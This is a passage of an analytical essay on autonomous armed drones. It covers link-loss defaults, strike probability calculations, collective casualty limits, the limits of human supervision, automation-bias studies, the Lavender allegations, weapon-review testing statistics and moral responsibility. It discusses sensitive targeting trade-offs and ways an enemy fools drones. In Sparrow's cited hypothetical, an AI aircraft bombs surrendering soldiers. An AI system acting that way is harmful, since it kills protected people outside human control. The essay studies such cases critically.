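An enemy with a jammer can turn back every drone set to return when it loses its link. An army under heavy jamming therefore has a strong incentive to set its drones to attack instead, even though this removes the operator's veto and puts much of the risk on civilians near the target.

One default for the whole flight is too crude. A more cautious design would depend on when the link failed:

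| When the link fails | Default |
|---|---|
| The drone is searching, and nobody has approved a target | Do not attack; circle somewhere safe or return |
| A person has approved this target, but the dive has not begun | Wait for the link; let the approval expire |
| The drone is diving and can still abort | Continue only while every check passes |
| The drone can no longer abort | None, because no choice remains |

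How quickly an approval should expire depends on the place. If one person enters the hazard area every 40 seconds on average, as might happen in a town, the chance that nobody has entered is 78 per cent after ten seconds and 22 per cent after a minute. An approval there is of little use after a minute unless the drone can check for new arrivals itself. Far out at sea, with no other ships around, an approval might last for hours.

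This design would prevent some attacks that an operator would have approved. A drone may also run short of power while waiting, so its software can reserve enough to reach a landing place agreed before launch. The software should not rely only on satellite navigation to get there, because an enemy who jams the link may also falsify the drone's position data.

### The value of a second look

Waiting gives the drone another chance to identify the target, but the target may leave. The detector that watched 1,000 vehicles shows how to weigh the two. After one alert, the probability that the vehicle is military is 0.393. With a gain of 1 for striking a military vehicle and a loss of 9 for striking a civilian one, as in the 90 per cent threshold, striking at once is worth

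$$0.393\times1-0.607\times9\approx-5.1$$

Leaving is worth 0. The drone could also look again with an independent sensor that has the same error rates, and strike only if it gets a second alert. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle is still there, this is worth

$$0.8\,(0.393\times0.95\times1-0.607\times0.03\times9)\approx0.17$$

The first product inside the brackets is the gain from military vehicles that trigger a second alert, and the second is the loss from civilian vehicles that do.

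Across all 48 or so alerts, a drone that strikes every time hits 19 military vehicles and about 29 civilian ones. If it requires a second alert before striking, it hits fewer than one civilian vehicle but still hits about 14 military ones.

At a value of 0.17, a second look is worth taking only if its downsides amount to less than about a sixth of the gain from destroying one vehicle. Those downsides might be the fuel used or the risk of losing the drone, and they could be much greater if the vehicle might open fire during the delay.

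The calculation also depends heavily on the two sensors' false alerts being independent. If the second sensor repeats more than about 7 per cent of the first sensor's false alerts, a double alert is less than 90 per cent reliable and the drone should leave anyway. A second pass with the same camera could easily repeat a larger share than that.

With independent sensors, even two alerts may be too few to justify a strike. After the second alert, the probability is about 95 per cent and an immediate strike is worth 0.53. A third look, again with an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle stays, is worth 0.71. The drone should look once more as long as the vehicle is at least 60 per cent likely to remain. After a third alert it should strike, because another look would add too little information to justify the risk of losing the target.

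### Several drones and one limit

A harm limit that works for one drone can fail when several attack together. Suppose 20 people are standing near a truck, and each warhead has a 10 per cent chance of hurting each of them. One attack is expected to hurt two people, which is below a limit of three. If five drones arrive at once and each checks only its own estimate, all five will attack. Together they are expected to hurt about eight people.

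The later drones also add much less military advantage. If each has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the truck, the benefits and costs are:

| Drone | Added chance of destroying the truck | Added expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 2.0 |
| Second | 21% | 1.8 |
| Third | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 0.6% | 1.3 |

The fifth drone would hurt more than one person for almost no military gain, but its own calculation still shows two casualties and a 70 per cent chance of destroying a truck.

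Attacking in turn would solve much of this. If each drone attacks only when it sees that the truck has survived the previous attack, the chance of destroying the truck is still 99.8 per cent, but the expected number of casualties falls from about 8.2 to 2.7. The drones need a fixed order and a clear view for this, but no radio link. But the truck could drive away or be hidden by smoke. Rescuers may also run towards the wounded, so each drone has to count the people again before it attacks.

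The same problem occurs over a whole campaign. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. At that rate, the system would find 18,250 in a year. If each attack were expected to kill an average of 0.5 civilians, attacking every target would raise the expected civilian deaths for the year from 50 to more than 9,000, even if each attack was proportionate when judged alone.

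Shereshevsky argues that armies, which are never legally required to attack, used to hold back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target, and that AI removes this practical limit. He and Yuval Shany consider presuming that AI-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that both proposals could reward an enemy for placing its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether an army determined to destroy as much as possible would do much less damage without AI. His argument is theoretical, but because civilian deaths add up as strikes increase, it strengthens the case for a fixed limit on the total allowed.

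### What a human supervisor can do

Having a person watch and intervene seems to be a simple remedy for many of these problems, but that person needs enough time, the right information and a real option to refuse.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, presents a fictional case in which an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that a computer recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser has thirty seconds, which might be enough to confirm that a target is still in an open field, but not to find out who owns a building or why people are gathering outside it.

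Supervising several drones divides this time further. If one person supervises six drones and each raises an alert every three minutes, an alert arrives every 30 seconds on average. If each review takes 30 seconds, the supervisor has no spare time, so a queue will build up when alerts arrive together.

Even an alert operator can receive control too late. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people watched videos of drone flights, heard a signal when the situation became critical and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The researchers designed the last trial so that every action led to a crash. Programmers can create the same situation by accident if their software hands over control only after no safe options remain.

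Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) claims that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions". That is too sweeping, since a person watching one slow drone over open country may have several minutes to intervene. The claim is much more plausible for a fast missile or a large swarm. Slowing the weapon down would give the supervisor more time, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes the tension in buying an autonomous system and then restricting its autonomy so that people can control it.

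Extra time won't help an operator if the display leaves out the important facts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with drone swarms, argues that control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty and whether they can contest and override its decisions. Suppose the screen shows a close-up of the truck and "92 per cent", while the taxi is outside the frame. An operator who approves the strike has checked the truck's identity but could not check the danger to the taxi's passengers.

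Software can narrow the choice before the operator sees it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, and warns that the system frames the decision before a human formally makes it. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from relying too heavily on a recommendation when the alternatives are still on the screen. If the software has removed the option to wait for the taxi to leave, even a sceptical commander may not think of it.

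Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which a commander adjusts too little from the first figure on the screen. If the software estimates two casualties and the commander then sees a bus arrive, the commander's revised estimate may stay too close to two. One remedy is to ask for the commander's own estimate before showing the computer's.

### Automation bias in accidents and experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can cause a person to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

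The classic military case dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) lists among the causes failures in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, human errors, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The accidents show that people in charge of a weapon won't always catch its mistakes, but two complicated accidents can't show how often automation bias occurs.

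People can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

To study these tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser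 as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Willingness to switch after AI advice was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more confident in AI than either ignorance or expertise does. People also switched more often on harder tasks and when they had done badly in practice. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and only part of this reliance on AI is automation bias.

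In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted figures were about 8 and 18 per cent.

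This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the gap. The cadets did better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI, and the two surveys were three years apart. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but that adjustment can't account for every other difference between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 520 trials with advice would be expected, close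 to the published total of 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a more realistic system, a replica of software used in military targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in its two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and that more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

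These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, lists automation bias among the things that erode a decision-maker's capacity to apply the law. But approving fewer AI-recommended strikes doesn't necessarily mean catching the bad ones, since a person can reject 30 per cent of recommendations and still approve most of the mistakes. Likewise, the explanations that made participants trust the software more would improve safety only if trust rose more for good recommendations than for bad ones.

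Studies outside the military suggest that automation bias depends on both the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. This fits the difference between the cadets and the public.

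A large gap remains in the evidence on weapons that attack unless someone stops them. The aircraft experiments had participants respond to advice every time, so they couldn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the danger for a supervisor on the loop. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor may therefore be least attentive when a very reliable weapon makes a mistake after a long period without errors.

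Changing how software asks people for help could reduce the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them more accurate when the AI was right, but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. Asking people to solve smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers didn't produce this imbalance. A weapon's display could likewise show the operator the question "How many people are in the street?" before it shows the recommendation to attack.

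### The Lavender allegations

The best-known allegations of careless human review concern Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender only recommended people as targets, and a person had to approve each strike, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon.

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published a long investigation of the system, relying on anonymous intelligence officers (Fortune, 2024). According to passages quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one officer said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They allegedly did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites The Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. Another officer, whom Dorsey quotes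 from the +972 report, said that strikes on some Hamas members could kill 20 civilians without special permission.

The Israeli army rejected this account of the human role, saying that the computer's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds, which came from anonymous sources, were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way Lavender was used to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted.

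If the reported figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly listed. Confirming that a target was male would have caught the women listed by mistake but none of the civilian men. However long they spend on each name, reviewers need evidence that could expose an error, such as the intelligence that put the name on the list. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or roughly 39 days for 20 analysts working eight hours a day.

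Automation bias also may not be the right explanation. The investigation alleged that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who did so would be following policy, whatever he thought of the software. Training officers to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the army also gave them the time to check names and the authority to remove them.

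## Testing the programmed decisions before use

Before an army uses an armed drone, it has to find out whether the decisions in the software are lawful and how often they will be wrong. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers the legal question. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This check is called a weapon review. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

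### What a weapon review must establish

In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the ICRC says reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They first ask whether a treaty or customary law bans the weapon outright, as with poison. If not, they ask whether soldiers could use it within the general rules, for example by directing it at a military target and limiting its effects. Reviewers don't have to foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

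A weapon can pass a review for one use and fail it for another, as with the Scud missiles. Reviewers can demand changes to the weapon before approving it, or attach conditions to their approval that then go into the rules of engagement. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) argues that a review of military AI should identify the conditions for lawful use instead of simply permitting or prohibiting the system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) similarly argues that reviews can help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully.

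The American review asks whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a banned category. The drone near the clinic could pass all three tests, since it might work well in open country. The lawyers then consider restrictions on the weapon's use, which is the more useful part of the review.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a weapon sent to attack troop carriers. This use is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. The ICRC gives no error rate. If one civilian lorry in 1,000 triggered the weapon, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of a wrong attack in an area with ten such lorries, and about five wrong attacks in an area with 5,000. Reviewers therefore need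 to know how much civilian traffic to expect as well as the error rate.

### Perception, rules and acceptability

Testers have to examine three things, and each needs its own method:

| What to test | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Does the drone register what is really there? | Show it scenes whose contents the testers know |
| Rule-following | Given the facts, does it do what its rules require? | Enter exact facts and compare the response with the written rules |
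| Acceptability | Are the rules themselves good enough? | Ask commanders, lawyers and others to judge sample decisions |

A drone can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The simulations of Arkin's ethical governor tested whether it followed its rules when given correct information about the scene. On a dark road, the same program could correctly apply a rule protecting bystanders and still attack with bystanders present, because the detector had missed them.

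Correct code can also implement a bad rule. If a program used the misprinted proportionality formula from 2023, a tester who compared the code with the formula would find that they matched, and only someone who looked at the resulting decisions would notice the mistake.

Testing only the complete drone can miss errors that cancel each other out. Suppose the detector counts twice as many people as are present, and someone has mistakenly set the casualty limit at twice the intended figure. The drone's decisions will look right in every trial. If an update then corrects the detector, the limit will allow twice as many casualties as the commanders intended.

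Zurek and colleagues give each legal test its own module, with clear inputs and outputs, which makes it easier to check each one separately. Explicit rules also allow a more complete check than images do. If the rules depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations, but nobody can check every picture a camera might take.

The complete drone still needs trials, because its parts affect one another. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that software for movement or fuel can determine how well the targeting software performs. For example, a low-battery routine might cut short the second look at a truck. Cools and Maathuis report that a weapon's reliability can't be fully assured because its subsystems interact unpredictably.

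### What a series of clean trials proves

Wrong attacks should be rare, which makes their frequency hard to measure. Suppose a drone makes a wrong attack in a share $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a wrong attack is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this at 5 per cent gives the upper limit on $p$ that a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

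The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent trials with no wrong attack | True error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A tester who sees one wrong attack needs 473 trials to claim an error rate below 1 per cent, while a tester who sees none needs 299.

Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* describes the reported Ukrainian trial of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut as a one-off weapons test. Such a small trial can establish little. Even if each drone counted as an independent trial and none attacked wrongly, the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent. If no civilians were nearby, the trial gave no evidence about whether the drones would spare them.

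A trial is evidence that a drone avoids wrong attacks only if the drone had a chance to make one. A drone that flies 300 times over an empty range will make no wrong attacks, and neither will one whose detector is too poor to find any vehicle. Testers should therefore report how many civilian vehicles the drone passed over and how many real targets it found.

They also have to say what the error rate is a percentage of. In the earlier example, 980 civilian vehicles passed below the drone. If the drone wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it sees, it will make about one wrong attack per 1,000 vehicles of all kinds, which might be a single day's traffic. Keeping wrong attacks to one in 100 such days would require an error rate of about 0.001 per cent of civilian vehicles. Demonstrating that rate would take nearly 300,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles without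 a wrong attack.

Developers can also get a series of trials without errors by testing enough versions of a drone. If every version has a true error rate of 1 per cent, each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a wrong attack. After 14 versions, there is about an even chance that at least one has done so. A reviewer who sees only the successful series will be misled, so the developer should have to hand over the failed ones too.

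### Repeated scenes and changed conditions

Simulation makes it easy to run thousands of trials, but many of them may be nearly identical. Suppose a developer builds 30 streets and runs each 100 times with small changes in the traffic. If a street's layout alone decides whether the drone makes a mistake, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

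Real cases usually fall in between. Statisticians use a rough correction for $m$ runs of each scene:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar the results from one scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and the limit is about 5 per cent. The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a series with no errors, so they have to assume a value or build more streets. Building more streets is better, but all of them may share a mistake in the simulator, such as people who never crouch. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, therefore requires developers to check and update digital models with data from live trials.

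The limit on the error rate also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose 3,000 daytime trials without an error support an error rate below 0.1 per cent, but one mission in twenty runs into dusk, when the drone is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The overall error rate could then be about 1.1 per cent.

Knowing how the software reaches its answers would help testers predict such failures. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* warns that without an explanation, reviewers may be unable to foresee a system's effects. Kwik and Van Engers go further and argue that using fully opaque AI could violate the law. That seems too strict for a weapon used only in well-tested conditions, since trials can limit the error rate even if nobody understands the software. Opacity matters more outside those conditions, where there is neither a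 trial nor an explanation to rely on.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the drone fails. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, false signals and deception. Trials should therefore include a team that tries to fool the drone with decoys, jamming, dirty lenses and outdated maps. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these results, because the team chooses its tricks deliberately. Even if the team fails to fool the drone 300 times, an enemy may still find a trick that works and use it repeatedly.

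### Retesting after updates

McKee and Colclough, two US Army officers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that armies may need to update targeting software within hours. They use a scenario that military lawyers and engineers discussed in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors stop recognising them.

The update could introduce a new error. A network retrained on tanks covered in tyres might start to flag civilian lorries carrying tyres. Earlier clean trials are no evidence against this, because those trials used a different version of the software. Replaying recordings from them takes little time and can show whether old mistakes have returned, but the recordings may not contain lorries with tyres. If a test range can run 50 independent live trials a day, 3,000 would take 60 days.

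US Army rules require a new legal review when soldiers change a weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects. McKee and Colclough ask whether retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics should count as such a change. The ICRC says any change affecting how the weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. The ICRC's rule is safer here because the tyre update does not alter the drone's intended use but may change which vehicles it hits.

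McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system while regional commands review changes to it. Either approach would save time on paperwork but wouldn't supply the missing trials. One compromise is to require a human to approve every attack by an updated drone until the drone has passed enough trials.

Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* recommends change logs that show a state exactly what differs between versions. These work well for explicit rules, where changing one line affects cases that a tester can identify. Retraining a neural network can change thousands of settings at once, and a list of them won't show which lorries the drone now misidentifies, so the developer has to run the perception tests again.

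### Keeping use within the tested conditions

An army needs limits on how it uses the drone, as well as software that blocks attacks in untested conditions. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention, which would help keep the fielded weapon the same as the one tested.

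Limiting the number of attacks is especially useful when there is little test evidence. With an error rate of 1 per cent, five attacks carry at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting any wrong target, while 500 independent attacks would almost certainly hit at least one. An army whose system has completed 300 trials without an error could reasonably allow five attacks but not 500.

According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armies generally use existing autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a person supervising. The ICRC (2026) has since warned that armies are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target. A good safety record against incoming missiles is weak evidence of how a drone will treat lorries in a town.

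### Judging the rules

Measurement can show how often a drone would hit civilians, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate policy that combines the likelihood and severity of harm with the strength of the evidence. They want a forum of different interested groups to set the acceptable level of risk, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs in it when weapons are used across borders.

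An army testing a single weapon can convene a panel of commanders and lawyers. Before seeing the drone's decision, each member would read the facts of a sample case and decide whether to attack, so that the drone's choice doesn't influence their own. Some cases should come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as a convoy beside a cemetery and the same convoy beside a hospital. This pair would have exposed the odd difference in how Arkin's governor protected cemeteries and hospitals.

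The panel won't always agree. Zurek and colleagues note that equally reasonable commanders might differ over bombing a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting. If the panel splits 12 to 8, either decision by the drone is defensible, but if 19 of the 20 members would hold fire and the drone attacks, the rule needs to be changed. The panel should also see the expected deaths across a whole campaign. It needs some members from outside the army, since officers may share a tendency to overrate military advantage.

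### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring a drone in use can reveal errors the trials missed, but the army should decide beforehand what findings would make it stop using the drone. Suppose reviewers approved a drone on the claim that at most 0.1 per cent of its attacks are wrong. If investigators find two wrong attacks among the first 100, the claim is probably false, because if it were true, two or more would occur in only about one in 200 such series. The army should then suspend the drone and review it again, as the ICRC's guide recommends when new evidence about a weapon's performance appears.

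A drone that explodes on its target destroys its recordings, and jamming may stop it from sending them first. Armies would have to rely on other aircraft or visits to the site for evidence about those attacks. If they count only the attacks with surviving video, they may leave out the jammed flights, in which no operator could have corrected a mistake.

### Audits and secrecy

Audits of how the Pentagon tests its weapons are easier to find than test results for any particular autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

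*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies didn't fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, and it made 13 recommendations.

In June 2026 the GAO reported that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and broadly DOT&E can oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of weapons on a faster acquisition route. The audit covers weapons in general, so it doesn't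 show that any autonomous weapon is unsafe. But software that changes frequently needs more testing, and DOT&E has fewer people to oversee that testing.

DOT&E still publishes an unclassified annual report, most recently the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). According to POGO, an American watchdog group, the Pentagon removed the website links to these reports, citing operational security, but the files remained online. POGO has republished the reports.

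Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish the findings of their reviews. Other parties to the protocol can ask only about the procedure. Even the reviewers may lack important facts, because companies hold much of the test data and may treat it as a trade secret. The ICRC's guide says that a state buying a weapon can't simply rely on the seller's opinion that it is lawful, so the purchase contract should give reviewers access to the data and the right to order their own tests.

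Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since an enemy can exploit a drone's known weaknesses. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could still build confidence by disclosing how and when they review weapons and which standards they apply. A state could also publish how many independent trials it ran, how many ended in a wrong attack and whether the testers worked for the developer. Outsiders could then calculate the 3/n limit without learning how to defeat the weapon. They would still have to trust that the trials resembled the conditions in which the state uses the drone.

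## Moral responsibility for a machine's harmful choice

Even a well-tested drone will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Most people would blame a pilot who carelessly bombed a clinic. But if an autonomous drone bombs one, the programmers may have worked carefully, the commander may have followed the rules, and perhaps no person chose the target. A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist and whether they are a reason to give up autonomous weapons.

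### How the gap arises

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the view that people deserve blame only for what they could control, and only if they knew the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, instructions for use divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

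Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. He imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and uses this record to choose its route. Later, it drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sensible learning method, but the rover's choice depended on data it had gathered on Mars.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too costly. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

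1. The programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the machine has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
2. The commander is not to blame if the machine really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence its choice without determining it.
3. The machine is not to blame, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and a machine can't suffer.
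4. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the fourth step by saying that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

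### Control and foresight

Sparrow is writing about machines that form and revise their own aims. He acknowledges that the autonomous weapons of his day resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. The drone near the clinic is like the artillery, because its software compares scores with limits that people set. Any gap in responsibility for such a drone's actions could come only from their unpredictability.

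Programmers can't predict how a neural network will respond to every picture, even if it stops learning before launch, but they can measure how often it is wrong. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote because they can't rule out a particular error. He is right that they can't, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A man who fires a rifle over a hill towards a village doesn't know whom he will hit, if anyone. Likewise, whoever sets the certainty threshold for a fleet of drones can predict roughly how many attacks will hit civilians, but not which ones.

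Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who can act beyond their commander's control but are too immature to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, and they think its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm those children are clearly responsible for the children's killings. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, as when someone gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home.

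*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies similarly that Sparrow's commander controlled the choice to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. This shows that somebody is responsible for the launch, but not how much blame they deserve. Every weapon can go wrong, so foreseeing a possible error isn't enough for blame. The commander is to blame only if they also took too large a risk or had too weak a reason for taking it.

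Chance also makes it difficult to assign blame. Suppose two commanders carelessly launch identical drones over similar towns, and only one drone kills a family. The commanders are equally guilty if blame depends on the risk they took, but if it depends on the outcome, one is guiltier because of bad luck.

The commander in Sparrow's example may also be guilty only of carelessness, although the surrendering soldiers seem to be victims of a deliberate massacre. Whether this leaves some blame unassigned depends on whether the software is an agent. If it isn't, as *The Start Button Problem* holds, nobody killed the soldiers deliberately, and there is only carelessness to blame anyone for.

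### Blaming the machine

Sparrow considers several ways to punish a machine, including locking it up and destroying it. He argues that these would be punishments only if the machine suffered and we would owe it something if we punished it by mistake. A machine like that would have moral standing, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army that retrains or scraps a faulty drone is fixing a fault rather than punishing the drone.

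Sparrow expects people to baulk at holding a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Each read one version of his story, in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions and showed considerable willingness to hold the AI pilot morally responsible.

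Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on which party had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human, and that blaming one party reduced blame for the other. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a mind, and warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

These studies measure whom people blame, which doesn't establish who deserves blame. But they suggest that an army could escape some criticism by announcing that "the AI chose the target". The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame their technology. If people blame those who break norms, as Meier and colleagues found, an inquiry could keep blame on people by stating which rules they broke before the launch.

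### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

A mistaken attack may result from several small failures. Perhaps the programmers trained the detector on too few evening pictures, the testers stopped testing at sunset, and the commander launched an hour late. None of them deserves full blame for the deaths, but the army as a whole may. It can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary people also spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved.

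*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". If 20 people each accept a twentieth of the blame, each may have little reason to act differently next time. Holding the army responsible should therefore not replace asking what each person did.

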